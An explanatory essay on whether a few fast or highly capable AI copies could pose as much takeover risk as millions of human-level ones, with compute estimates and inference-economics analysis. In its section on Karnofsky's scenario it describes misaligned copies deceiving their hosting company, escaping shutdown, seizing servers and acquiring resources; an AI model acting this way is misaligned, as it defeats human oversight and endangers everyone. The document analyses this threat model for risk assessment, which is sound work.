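# Whether a few faster or more capable AI copies can threaten as much as millions of human-level ones

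## Number, speed and capability: what is being compared

Once a developer has trained an AI model, it can run many copies at once, each working on its own task. The chips needed for a large training run are enough to run a great many copies. Some writers on AI risk argue from this that AI systems no cleverer than people could come to rival humanity in numbers, and might then overpower it. Holden Karnofsky makes this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, for several hundred million human-level copies. Measuring AI power by how many human-equivalent copies could run at once can be called the headcount framing.

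The number of AI copies doesn't show how fast or capable each one is. Suppose one developer could run ten million copies that work at human level and human speed, another could run a thousand that think a hundred times faster than a person, and a third could run ten that are each far more capable than any person. It is not obvious which developer's systems would be hardest to stop if they turned on people, or how many ordinary copies it would take to match one faster or more capable copy.

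Popular accounts tend to combine these cases. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes a January 2026 essay in which Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, asks readers to imagine 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. Fortune (2026) reports a forecast from the same essay that by about 2027 computing clusters will be large enough to run millions of instances, each at superhuman speed. Because this scenario combines numbers, speed and ability, readers cannot work out from it how much of the danger would remain if AI had only one of these advantages.

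### The terms

A copy, or instance, is one running process of a trained AI model, with its own context (the text it is working from) and its own task. Two copies of the same model have the same training, but neither has information about what the other is doing unless messages pass between them.

Serial speed is how fast one copy thinks and acts. It is usually measured in tokens per second, because language models write in tokens, chunks of text about the size of a short word, and each token depends on the ones before it. Comparisons with people can use a multiple of human speed instead. Throughput is the total number of tokens per second that all copies produce together. A million copies writing 50 tokens a second and 100,000 copies writing 500 have the same throughput, 50 million tokens a second. Both groups would take about as long to translate a large collection of documents, which can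 be divided among the copies, but the faster copies would finish a single long proof sooner if each step depended on the last.

Per-copy capability is how hard a task one copy can do, given ample time. A copy that needs a month to prove a theorem is capable of proving it, while one that would still be stuck after a century is not. Capability is the hardest of the quantities to measure because it has no natural unit. "Ten times as many" and "ten times as fast" have clear meanings, but "ten times as capable" could mean several things.

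Running more copies and running them faster both use inference compute, meaning the chips, memory and power that run a trained model rather than train one.

Takeover means AI systems gaining control over humanity against its will, in a way humans cannot reverse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly describes the risk as AI that is misaligned with humanity and able to overpower it. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* uses a narrower concept, "defeat", for a world in which AI could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

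### Multiplying the three together

The simplest way to put the quantities on one scale is to multiply them:

effective labour = number × speed × capability

Speed and capability are measured here as multiples of an ordinary human worker's. Ten million copies at human level and speed amount to ten million workers. A thousand human-level copies running at a hundred times human speed amount to 100,000 workers, a hundredth as many. Ten very capable copies would each have to do the work of a million people to match the ten million.

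The formula makes the strong assumption that one copy running at a hundred times human speed counts for exactly as much as a hundred copies at human speed, whatever the work is and however many copies are already running. Economists call inputs that can replace each other at a constant rate perfect substitutes. The formula also treats a more capable copy as equivalent to a fixed number of ordinary ones.

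Published models make versions of the same assumption. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates the number of copies by dividing effective inference compute by the compute needed to run one copy, and assumes that each copy substitutes perfectly for a human AI researcher. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) divides the tokens a developer can generate in a day by the tokens equivalent to one researcher's working day, and gets about 20 million researchers. That calculation uses only total throughput, so it would give the same answer for a huge number of slow copies as for a small number of fast ones with the same combined output.

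*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests a more flexible model, in which effective AI labour is C^γ × K, where C is capability, K is inference compute and the exponent γ (gamma) sets how much capability is worth relative to quantity. Doubling capability is worth as much as doubling the compute if γ is 1, and as much as quadrupling it if γ is 2. This improves on the plain product, but K still combines number and speed, and a large enough K can always make up for a low C. The value of γ is also hard to determine, and the paper describes the science of AI capabilities as in its infancy.

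### Diminishing returns and thresholds

The product formula is probably close to right for translating a warehouse of documents, but it can go wrong in at least two ways on other work.

Extra copies may add less and less, because they repeat one another's work or wait for one another's results. If, for illustration, output grows with the square root of the number of copies, a hundred copies do the work of ten, and ten million do the work of about 3,160. A thousand copies do the work of only about 32, but if each is a hundred times faster, the total is again about 3,160. Without these diminishing returns, the ten million would do a hundred times as much work as the thousand fast copies. The ten million still do more if the power to which the number of copies is raised, known as the parallel exponent, is above one half, but the thousand fast copies do more if it is below.

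A job may also contain a step that a copy of a given ability is unlikely to find, or cannot find at all, and this difference determines whether adding copies can help. If each copy has a one in a thousand chance of finding the step, and can recognise the answer when it appears, a thousand independent attempts will produce at least one success about 63 percent of the time, and ten thousand will almost always produce one. If the chance is one in a billion, ten million attempts will produce a success about 1 percent of the time. If the chance is zero, no number of copies is enough. A few hundred failed attempts are too few to tell which of these cases applies.

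The table shows the opening example under each rule, in units of one human worker. Counting each of the ten more capable copies as a thousand people is an arbitrary choice.

| | Plain product | Square root of the number | Job with a step beyond human ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten million copies, human level and speed | 10,000,000 | about 3,160 | 0 |
| A thousand copies, 100 times human speed | 100,000 | about 3,160 | 0 |
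| Ten copies, each worth 1,000 people | 10,000 | about 3,160 | possible, if they clear the bar |

The middle column shows an exact tie only because the numbers are round. The large gaps in the first column are no more reliable, because they come from a rule about how work adds up and not from anything known about the copies.

Real projects mix tasks that AI can do with tasks that it cannot. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research this way, as a continuous range of tasks. Capability determines how much of the range AI can take on, and efficiency determines how much work a given stock of chips delivers. The tasks are complements, so plenty of one makes up only poorly for a shortage of another. More copies therefore help with the tasks that AI can already do, while the rest go at the pace of the human researchers. The model assumes that AI never covers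 the whole range. The paper calls this assumption particularly important, and without it the human bottleneck could disappear.

### Amdahl's law

Computer designers argued over a close relative of this problem in the 1960s, when they had to choose between building one faster machine and wiring many machines together. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, spoke up for the single machine. About 40 percent of the instructions in ordinary production runs went on data housekeeping, which seemed to be sequential by nature. Even if designers cut this share to a half or nearly a third, he reckoned, the housekeeping alone would hold the whole system to five to seven times the sequential rate. His paper contains no equations. The formula that now bears his name is a later statement of the argument:

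speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Here p is the fraction of the job's original time taken by the part that an improvement speeds up, and k is how many times faster that part becomes. The rest, 1 − p, takes as long as before.

Saylor Academy gives the standard example, a program in which 95 percent of the work can run in parallel. If the whole job takes one worker 20 hours, one of those hours is work that can't be divided. Compared with one worker, ten finish 6.9 times as fast, a hundred 16.8 times and a thousand 19.6 times. No number of workers can finish 20 times as fast, and going from a thousand to ten million saves about a minute.

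The law limits the gains from speed as well as from numbers, but a different part of the job stays slow in each case. Extra copies cannot shorten a chain of steps in which each needs the result of the last. A faster copy can shorten that chain, but it still has to wait while cells grow in a dish, a part arrives by ship or an official answers a letter. Suppose a 100-day project consists of 10 days of unavoidable waiting, 30 days of thinking that must go in order and 60 days of thinking that copies can divide up. A hundred copies finish it in about 41 days, and one copy at a hundred times the speed finishes it in about 11. If the project instead has 60 days of waiting, 5 of ordered thinking and 35 of divisible thinking, the hundred copies need about 65 days and the fast copy about 60, so speed loses nearly all its advantage over numbers.

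Amdahl's law fits greater capability less well, because it assumes a fixed list of steps, and a more capable worker may find a way to skip some of them.

Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, made a well-known objection to applying the law too widely. Three physics programs at Sandia National Laboratories ran between 1,016 and 1,021 times faster on 1,024 processors, although Amdahl's formula allows only about 110 to 200 times for their serial shares of 0.4 to 0.8 percent. The formula assumes a problem of fixed size, but scientists with a bigger machine usually run a finer simulation in the same time, and nearly all the added work can be done in parallel. The objection also applies to AI copies. Almost any number of them can usefully search for security flaws across all the world's software. But finding the flaw in one particular system before its owner repairs it is a job of fixed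 size with a deadline, so Amdahl's limit still applies.

### Bostrom's three forms and Ngo's (t,n)-AGI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence does all that a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom expected speed to help most with tasks that require a long sequence of steps, and collectives to excel at tasks that can be divided into parts. He thought some problems might be solvable only by a quality superintelligence. He also thought that any of the forms could in time build the others, so they differ in what each can do directly. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide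 to the chapter, suggests that a fast mind can do anything a comparable collective can, at least as well, because it need not split the work and loses less to communication. A person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one. The guide mentions the variety of knowledge in a group as a possible exception, but adds that a single fast system could also vary its approach.

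In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo defines levels of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by comparison with human performance. A "t-AGI" beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. A one-hour AGI would have to beat them at answering exam papers and writing short articles, and a one-month AGI at founding a company or making scientific discoveries. Ngo also defines a (t,n)-AGI, which beats any group of n humans working together for time t, and says that by superintelligence he typically means a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI.

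Both t and n describe the human side. Ngo deliberately leaves out how many copies the AI side runs and for how long, because he expects the main limit in most cases to be whether a system can do the task at all. If it can, he expects that a negligible share of the world's compute will almost always be enough. This is close to the threshold view, in which capability is scarce and copies are easy to run. One commenter on the post went further, guessing that if GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, could not answer a hard question in string theory in five minutes, it probably could not do so in a thousand years. But under the definition, either one brilliant system or a billion ordinary copies that worked together well enough could qualify as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI.

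## How the number of copies is estimated

The number of copies is the available inference compute divided by the compute one copy uses, but nobody knows either quantity for a human-level system. Published estimates range from tens of thousands of copies to billions, and much of the variation comes from different definitions of one copy.

### Karnofsky's calculation

In his 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky supposes that around 2036 a developer trains one system that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do. Training it takes about 10^30 FLOP (floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps a chip performs), and running one copy takes about 10^14 FLOP per second. Karnofsky took his inputs from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which forecasts the compute needed for transformative AI partly by comparison with the human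 brain.

Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10^16 seconds of running time, or about 317 million years. Karnofsky's estimate of several hundred million copies, each running for about a year, comes from this result. The number is so large because developers train a model once, and running each copy takes only a small fraction of the compute used for training. He compares this to Windows, which cost Microsoft far more to develop than it costs to run on one computer.

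Both inputs differ from Cotra's central estimates. The compute needed to run each copy is a tenth of her figure. The training compute is about ten times her central estimate of what will be available in 2036, and is near the 30th percentile of what training would need under one of her more optimistic assumptions. Karnofsky chose the figures to describe a scenario in which such AI arrives early, and says that her central assumptions would give even more copies. Raising only the compute needed to run each copy, to 10^15 FLOP per second, would reduce the total to about 32 million copy-years for the same training compute.

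The calculation gives copy-years, so the number of copies running at once also depends on how long training took. If training took a year, the same chips could run about 317 million copies at once. If it took 100 days, the chips must have been 3.65 times as powerful and could run nearly 1.2 billion.

Several hundred million copies would be more than a thousand times the workforce of Intel or Google, and between 5 and 10 percent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky assumes, for the sake of argument, that the copies coordinate and want to disempower humanity. Each might have the skills of a well-paid scientist, engineer or trader. Together they could earn money, rent more chips and find ways to run more copies on each chip, until they numbered in the billions.

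People could still switch off the servers, so the copies would need a place safe from shutdown. They might get one by recruiting human allies to rent property, or by deceiving the company that hosted them about what they were doing. From there they could build weapons, or infiltrate enough computer systems to disable everyone else's equipment. None of these steps requires superintelligence, which earlier arguments, including Bostrom's, relied on.

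In a footnote, he also allows that the developer might run fewer copies of a scaled-up model, or more copies of a scaled-down one, as long as their total productivity is at least that of several hundred million human-like copies. On this reading, "several hundred million" measures an amount of work, which a much smaller number of better copies could supply.

### Whether the argument needs hundreds of millions

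Karnofsky's conclusion may hold even with far fewer copies. In an appendix, he imagines that people deliberately restrict human-level AI to a tiny share of the world's computers, a situation he describes by quoting Carl Shulman: "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." A single AI that could break into enough servers might make a few copies of itself, recruit some human allies and start earning money to pay for more server space.

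In this version, the AI acquires a large population of copies along the way. At the start, it needs only enough per-copy capability to get into the servers unnoticed. The number of copies still matters later, because the plan works only if there are plenty of chips to capture or rent.

It may also be hard to put all of the several hundred million copies to work within a year. Like a manager who suddenly received a million new staff, a developer would have to give the copies jobs and decide which reported to which. A million drones watching a city might need little organisation, but a million researchers would have to do things in a sensible order and avoid undoing one another's work. Many of their inventions would then need prototypes, parts, trials and regulatory approval. More capable copies could supervise the rest, and companies would probably have had years of practice with weaker systems.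 Even so, a rival might catch up while the developer was still using only a fraction of the copies it could run.

The cost also makes it unlikely that a company would be left to run such a project alone. At 2021 prices of roughly a dollar per 10^17 FLOP, a training run of 10^30 FLOP would cost $10 trillion, about a tenth of the world's annual output. Prices will have fallen by 2036, but a government might well pay for and direct the project. It might use the copies for military work, at sites with their own power supply and protection against attack. The copies would then have much of what they struggle to obtain in Karnofsky's scenario, and it would matter little whether there were ten million or three hundred million of them.

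These replies make the large number less important, but it could also be too low, because Karnofsky counts only the compute used for training. A company whose copies could do any remote job would earn enough from each chip to outbid most other customers for rented ones, and a stolen model could run wherever the thieves found hardware. The copies might then run on a large share of the world's AI chips. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that this capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. Competition for chips or a government's security rules could still confine a developer to its own hardware for a while.

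### What a future copy would cost to run

A forecast also needs an estimate of how much compute a future model will take to run, and GPT-4 can serve as a starting point. It took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated that it used about 10^12 FLOP for each token. If the first human-level model takes 10,000 times as much training compute, spread over 100 days, the chips that train it can perform about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP per second. Suppose a copy counts as one person if it produces ten words a second, Davidson's deliberately high figure for everything a person writes, says and thinks.

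| How the running cost changes | FLOP per token | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Grows in step with training compute | 10^16 | about 170,000 |
| Grows with the square root of training compute | 10^14 | about 17 million |
| Stays at GPT-4's level | 10^12 | about 1.7 billion |

The middle row assumes that developers follow a standard training recipe and enlarge the model and its training data by the same factor. A model trained with 10,000 times the compute is then 100 times as large and needs 100 times as much compute per token to run. The top row would require developers to put all the extra compute into a larger model and none into more data, which is hard to justify. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, defended something like the bottom row in 2024. He observed that GPT-4 had become cheaper to use than GPT-3 was at its release, and inferred that efficiency gains were roughly cancelling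 out the growth in model size.

The estimate also depends on the assumed human speed. People type at about 52 words a minute and read at about 238. Using the typing speed instead of ten words a second makes every figure in the table more than eleven times larger and raises the bottom row to about 20 billion.

Other forecasters compare the chips with a brain instead of counting words. In a report for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. On that figure, the same chips run about 23 million copies. That is close to the table's middle row, but the agreement is weak evidence for either number, because his estimate leaves open whether developers will find software that efficient. Karnofsky's figure of 10^14 gives 230 million copies.

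### One company's chips, three conversions

Estimating the number of copies of an existing system does not require guessing about future training runs. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) estimates how many human-equivalent workers OpenAI could field on tasks its models could already do. It was written for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

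They estimated from press reports that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, for running models. These could perform about 10^25 FLOP a day, allowing for the fact that chips spend much of their time below full speed. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, probably needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, so the chips could generate between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day.

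Usage figures gave a second estimate of the same quantity. ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, that is about 16 trillion tokens a day, and adding a quarter for business customers brings the total to about 20 trillion. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion. Epoch AI compared this with Google's reported 35 trillion a day and found it plausible. This check is loose, because Google's figure is for tokens processed, which may include input as well as output.

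The remaining step is to decide how much of this output equals one person's working day.

| What one worker is taken to need | Amount per day | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| The computation of a human brain, at 10^15 FLOP per second | about 9 × 10^19 FLOP | about 100,000 |
| The tokens GPT-5 uses on software tasks that take people eight hours in total | 0.8 to 8 million tokens | 2.4 to 24 million |
| The tokens in eight hours of human thought, at 380 words a minute | about 240,000 tokens | about 80 million |

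Every row assumes the same chips, yet the highest count is about 800 times the lowest. Part of the gap arises because the brain comparison counts 24 hours of brain activity a day for each worker, while the other two count an eight-hour day. Using eight hours would raise the lowest figure to about 350,000. Using Karnofsky's lower estimate of the computation a brain needs would raise it another tenfold.

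The middle row uses tasks from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete by how long they take a skilled person. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. This is better evidence than a comparison of word rates because it is based on finished work, but all of the work was software. GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person would need in thought, so an estimate based on translation would give more copies.

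Epoch AI combined the token-based approaches and got a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The median is more than three times the workforce of the world's largest employer. But the estimate applies only to jobs that the models can do, and the interval is wide enough to be consistent with almost any claim about the size of OpenAI's digital workforce.

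A single exchange rate also hides large differences between kinds of work. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates that 6.8 million digital employees could match the output of 68 to 680 million people in code and documents, or 10 to 100 people each. On traditional desktop software, the same agents would be no faster than people and sometimes slower. In March 2026 the best agent succeeded on 72.7 percent of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer use, against 72.4 percent for people. Agents also needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps. Newer models may have narrowed the gap between the two kinds of work.

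Token counts have become harder to interpret as more of the traffic comes from agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out long tasks. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (2026) reports that agents on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many different models, used 7.3 trillion tokens in August against 1.4 trillion for human users, on a seven-day average. More than 85 percent of the agents' tokens came from cached prompts, which are earlier text that the model has stored and reuses. Dividing the agents' total by the token equivalent of a person's daily thinking would therefore overestimate the number of copies, because it would count the same text as new work each time it was reused.

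### Agents on the chips shipped through 2027

A year after the OpenAI estimate, Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* projected that 33 to 171 million agents would be running at once on frontier models at the end of 2027. This projection covers the world's AI chips instead of one company's, and it counts running agents without converting them into workers.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, base their estimate on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, because production of AI chips depends on it. They took projected shipments of this memory from 2025 through 2027, calculated how many chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300 it could equip, and multiplied by the number of agents each chip could serve. An agent here means one continuously running session of a model like those behind the coding tools Claude Code and Codex.

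Several assumptions push the total up. The estimate counts every chip as running agents, although developers also need chips for training and experiments. If only 44 percent went to running models, OpenAI's estimated share in 2025, the range would fall to roughly 15 to 75 million. Delays in building data centres could also leave some chips idle, and companies may not find paying work for so many agents. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of the compute served customers at current prices, annual revenue would have to reach $2.6 to $5.3 trillion, while the leading developers would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 even if their recent fivefold annual growth continued. Lack of demand would matter less to Karnofsky's argument, because a spreading AI would look for idle chips.

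The choice of model changes the count more than any of this. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient model that anyone can download. That is at least eleven times the number of frontier agents, entirely because each copy needs fewer computing resources. The count does not show whether eleven DeepSeek copies can do what one frontier copy can.

Li and Bye convert agents into people only to compare working hours. An agent can run for all 168 hours of the week, and a full-time employee works about 40, so the frontier agents would supply as many hours as 140 to 700 million employees. This comparison doesn't account for how much faster an agent works or how good the results are.

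How many agents fit on a chip depends on how fast each must run and how much text it must keep in view. The chip has to store a working record of each session's text, which takes up more memory as the text gets longer. NVIDIA describes a benchmark, AA-AgentPerf, that measures how many agents a system can serve while sending each one tokens above a set speed and starting its answer within a set time. Its requests average about 27,000 tokens. A stricter speed requirement lowers the number of agents the same machine can serve.

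Epoch AI's index of chip performance assumes much longer contexts. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian press report on the index, each agent has 262,000 tokens in memory and adds about a thousand with every request. When Epoch AI checked the index against real performance on the model Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half the throughput the index implied. A count of copies based on modelled figures like these could easily be twice the true number.

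Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* used the index to find that the world's capacity to run agents rose 4.6-fold from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. Raw computing capacity rose only 2.6-fold, because newer chips improved more in memory and communication than in arithmetic. Forecasts like Karnofsky's, which divide total FLOP by the FLOP needed to run one copy, don't account for this difference.

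### Whether early copies would be few

All these estimates assume that a copy can do its job with a moderate number of tokens. That may not hold for reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. These models can often solve harder problems by using more tokens, so the first system to match human experts may do so only at enormous expense per task. A developer could therefore reach human-level AI sooner by using reasoning, but be unable to afford many copies until well afterwards.

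If a model had to generate a thousand tokens for each one in a person's thinking, the 19 trillion tokens a day from OpenAI's chips in 2025 would support about 79,000 workers instead of 80 million. That many extra experts would be a noticeable addition to a company, but far fewer than a population that rivals humanity.

Known costs for work that models can already do are much lower than this. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 could do an hour's debugging for $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for a software engineer. In a 2026 experiment with automated alignment researchers, Anthropic spent about $22 an hour on each agent, which buys at most about 900,000 tokens at the model's list price. That is near the expensive end of the range for METR's tasks, but still cheaper than a human researcher. These examples don't fully answer the objection, though, because it concerns work at the limit of what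 a model can do, where a developer might accept a much higher cost.

Such costs have not stayed high for long. Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or about thirteenfold a year. At that rate, work that costs ten times too much becomes affordable in under a year, and work that costs a thousand times too much becomes affordable in about two years and nine months.

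On balance, this evidence supports a short period of scarcity. The benchmarks don't include months-long projects or work with other people, where costs may fall at a different rate. An earlier summary by Epoch AI found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level of performance chosen, so thirteenfold is near the slow end of the measured rates. Price is also an imperfect guide to the number of copies, because a company can lower its price by cutting its profit margin, which doesn't let its chips run any more copies. Halving the compute a task needs would let them run twice as many.

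Suppose the objection is right at first, and a developer can run only 79,000 copies of its first human-level system. If the whole fall in price came from needing less compute, the same chips could run about a million copies a year later and 13 million a year after that, before counting any new hardware. By then the developer would probably have a better, more expensive model and could run fewer copies of it. At any one time, the developer would have relatively few copies of its best system and many more of last year's, so the total would depend on which systems one counts.

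### Speed and capability inside the count

The OpenAI estimate of 80 million "human-equivalent" workers combines the number of copies with their speed and working hours. Nineteen trillion tokens a day is about 220 million a second. If each copy writes 50 tokens a second, a round number chosen for illustration, about 4.4 million copies are running at any moment. Human thought at 380 words a minute is a little over 8 tokens a second, so each copy is about six times as fast as a person. It also works three times as many hours in a day. Multiplying 4.4 million by six and by three gives about 80 million.

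Using METR's tasks instead of thinking speed makes the estimate reflect capability as well. GPT-5 needs 3 to 33 times as many tokens for a day's software work as a person's thinking would contain, and dividing 80 million by those factors gives the range of 2.4 to 24 million. A model that wasted fewer tokens on wrong turns, or wrote twice as fast on the same chips, would raise the count without more copies running.

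A human-equivalent count therefore already multiplies the number of copies by their speed and some part of their capability, much like the formula for effective labour. It includes how efficiently a model does the tasks in the comparison, but leaves out any ability to do tasks that no person could do. It is also easy to count speed twice, for example by citing "80 million human-equivalents" and then adding that AI thinks six times faster than people, when the first figure already includes that speed.

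The estimates of 7 million workers in 2025 and 33 to 171 million agents in 2027 don't form a trend, because they cover different sets of chips and only the 2025 estimate takes speed into account. The 2027 estimate counts sessions, however fast they run.

Some forecasts give the number of copies and their speed separately. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6 percent of its compute to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed. That could be reported as one million copies or as 50 million human-speed workers. The second figure assumes that humans think at ten words a second, or 600 a minute. At Epoch AI's slower estimate of 380 words a minute, the same copies would be equivalent to 79 million workers. None of the three figures accounts for the superintelligence each copy is supposed to have.

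## Trading copies for speed on the same chips

Most of the estimates so far set a speed for each copy, or ignored speed, and then counted how many copies the chips could run. But whoever operates the chips can choose the speed. The same hardware can run many slow copies or a few fast ones. At low speeds, doubling the speed of every copy roughly halves the number that can run. At higher speeds, doubling it reduces the number by much more than half, and beyond a certain point, running fewer copies doesn't make the rest any faster.

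### Why copies share a chip

A model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, sit in memory beside the chip's processor. For every token, the chip has to read the weights into the processor and do arithmetic with them. Its memory bandwidth is the rate at which it can read them. An H100 reads about 3.3 terabytes (TB) a second, so a small model of 8 billion weights, which fills 16 gigabytes (GB), takes about 4.8 milliseconds to read. A single copy can therefore write at most about 206 tokens a second. The arithmetic for one token takes only 16 microseconds, and the processor is idle for the rest of the time.

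Operators fill this idle time by batching. While the weights pass through the processor, it computes the next token for many copies at once. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, writes the time per token in the simplest case as

time = the larger of (size of weights / memory bandwidth) and (2 × number of weights × copies / arithmetic speed)

Only the second term grows with the number of copies. On an H100 with 16-bit weights, the two terms are equal at about 300 copies, whatever the size of the model. Adding copies up to that number doesn't slow the others, but each copy beyond it slows all of them and leaves total throughput the same.

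Running 30 copies on the chip instead of 300 would therefore waste 90% of its capacity without making any copy faster. To gain speed, the operator has to split the weights across several chips so that each chip has less to read.

### The memory each copy needs for itself

Each copy has a working record of its text, called the key-value cache. It stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens so the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new one. The chip has to read a copy's whole cache every time that copy writes a token. Batching doesn't reduce the amount of reading per copy, because every copy has a different cache.

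Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates throughput for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The weights take up 500 GB, and the rack can read them in about 0.87 milliseconds. With 8,500 tokens, a copy's cache is about 0.28 GB and adds only half a microsecond to the read time. In this idealised calculation, throughput rises until the rack is serving about 870 copies, when arithmetic, including processing new prompts, becomes the limit. With 25,000 tokens per copy, throughput stops rising at about 130 copies.

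At 128,000 tokens, each cache is about 4.5 GB, and reading the caches of 110 copies takes as long as reading the weights. Allowing for real-world inefficiency, Epoch AI estimates that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion output tokens a second from prompts of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million from prompts of 128,000. Epoch required that each user receive at least 35 tokens a second, so these totals correspond to at most 570 million copies with the shorter prompts and 14 million with the longer ones.

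Cache size also depends on the model's design. Mistral Large 2 stores about 360 kilobytes per token, roughly ten times as much as Kimi K2.6. Erdil calculates that at 100,000 tokens per copy, reading its caches takes longer than reading its weights once a batch has more than seven copies.

### Spreading one model over more chips

Dividing the weights among chips creates a new delay, because the chips have to exchange partial results several times in every layer of the model. Erdil counts four exchanges per layer, so a model with 80 layers, such as Meta's Llama 3 70B, needs 320 for each token. An exchange also takes longer when more chips take part in it. His simple formula for N chips is

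time per token = (exchanges × 2 microseconds × (√N − 1)) + (time for one chip to read all the weights / N)

More chips make the second term smaller and the first term larger. The table applies the formula to Llama 3 70B on H100s, with about 300 copies in each batch. It doesn't account for the model being too large to fit in one H100's memory.

| Chips sharing the weights | Tokens a second for each copy | Copies per chip |
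|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 303 |
| 8 | 155 | 38 |
| 26 | 235 | 12 |
| 100 | 162 | 3 |

The model runs fastest on 26 chips. With a hundred, it is slower and there are fewer copies, so there is no reason to use that many.

At this peak, copies run ten times as fast as on a single chip, and total throughput falls by a factor of only 2.6. Real systems lose more throughput because every exchange between chips carries data for every copy in the batch, and the network takes time to move it. Operators who want speed therefore have to shrink the batch as well as spread the weights over more chips. Erdil's full model, which includes this effect, gives an efficient arrangement for DeepSeek-V3 with 247 copies on 54 chips, each copy writing 116 tokens a second. The maximum is 215 tokens a second, with 14 chips serving a single copy. Less than a doubling of speed takes about 64 times as many chips per copy,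 although an operator who settled for slightly less than the maximum could probably use far fewer.

### 440,000 slow copies or 1,000 fast ones

Romeo Dean's compute forecast for AI 2027, published in April 2025, gives an example with much larger numbers. In it, 1,000 chips of a kind that an AI company might design for itself by 2027 run a model with 10 trillion weights, which take up 5 TB. Each chip has 17.8 TB of memory and 200 times the memory bandwidth of an H100. Each copy of the model has 20,000 tokens of text in its context.

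| | Many slow copies | Few fast copies |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sharing one set of weights | 1 | 10 |
| Copies in each batch | 440 | 10 |
| Memory read at each step | 16 TB | 5.3 TB |
| Tokens a second for each copy | 45 | 1,350 |
| Copies on 1,000 chips | 440,000 | 1,000 |
| Total tokens a second | 19.8 million | 1.35 million |

Moving from the slow arrangement to the fast one makes each copy 30 times faster, but cuts the number of copies 440-fold and total throughput about 15-fold. In the slow arrangement, the chips read 11 TB of cache and 5 TB of weights. In the fast one, nearly all the memory they read is weights, which only ten copies share.

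These are forecasts for chips that nobody has built, and some of the inputs are doubtful. The model's stated dimensions imply a cache of about 250 GB per copy, but fitting 440 copies on a chip leaves only 25 GB for each. Compressing the cache tenfold is plausible, since current models achieve more than that. Without that compression, each chip would hold 44 copies, and the ten fast copies would slow to about 960 tokens a second because they would have more cache to read. Chips would then give up 44 copies for one running 21 times as fast, which makes the trade much more favorable to speed. Longer texts would have the same effect. In SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference*, built from recorded sessions of coding agents, the median request contains about 142,000 tokens, seven times what Dean assumed.

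The speed estimate for the slow arrangement also ignores how fast the chips can do arithmetic. At two operations per weight, 440 copies writing 45 tokens a second need about 4 × 10^17 operations a second from each chip, four times its assumed rate at 16-bit precision. Moving to 4-bit numbers might quadruple the rate, but the chip would still have to run at almost 100 percent of its theoretical maximum. Epoch AI's tests suggest 65 percent is more realistic, which would reduce the speed to about 29 tokens a second.

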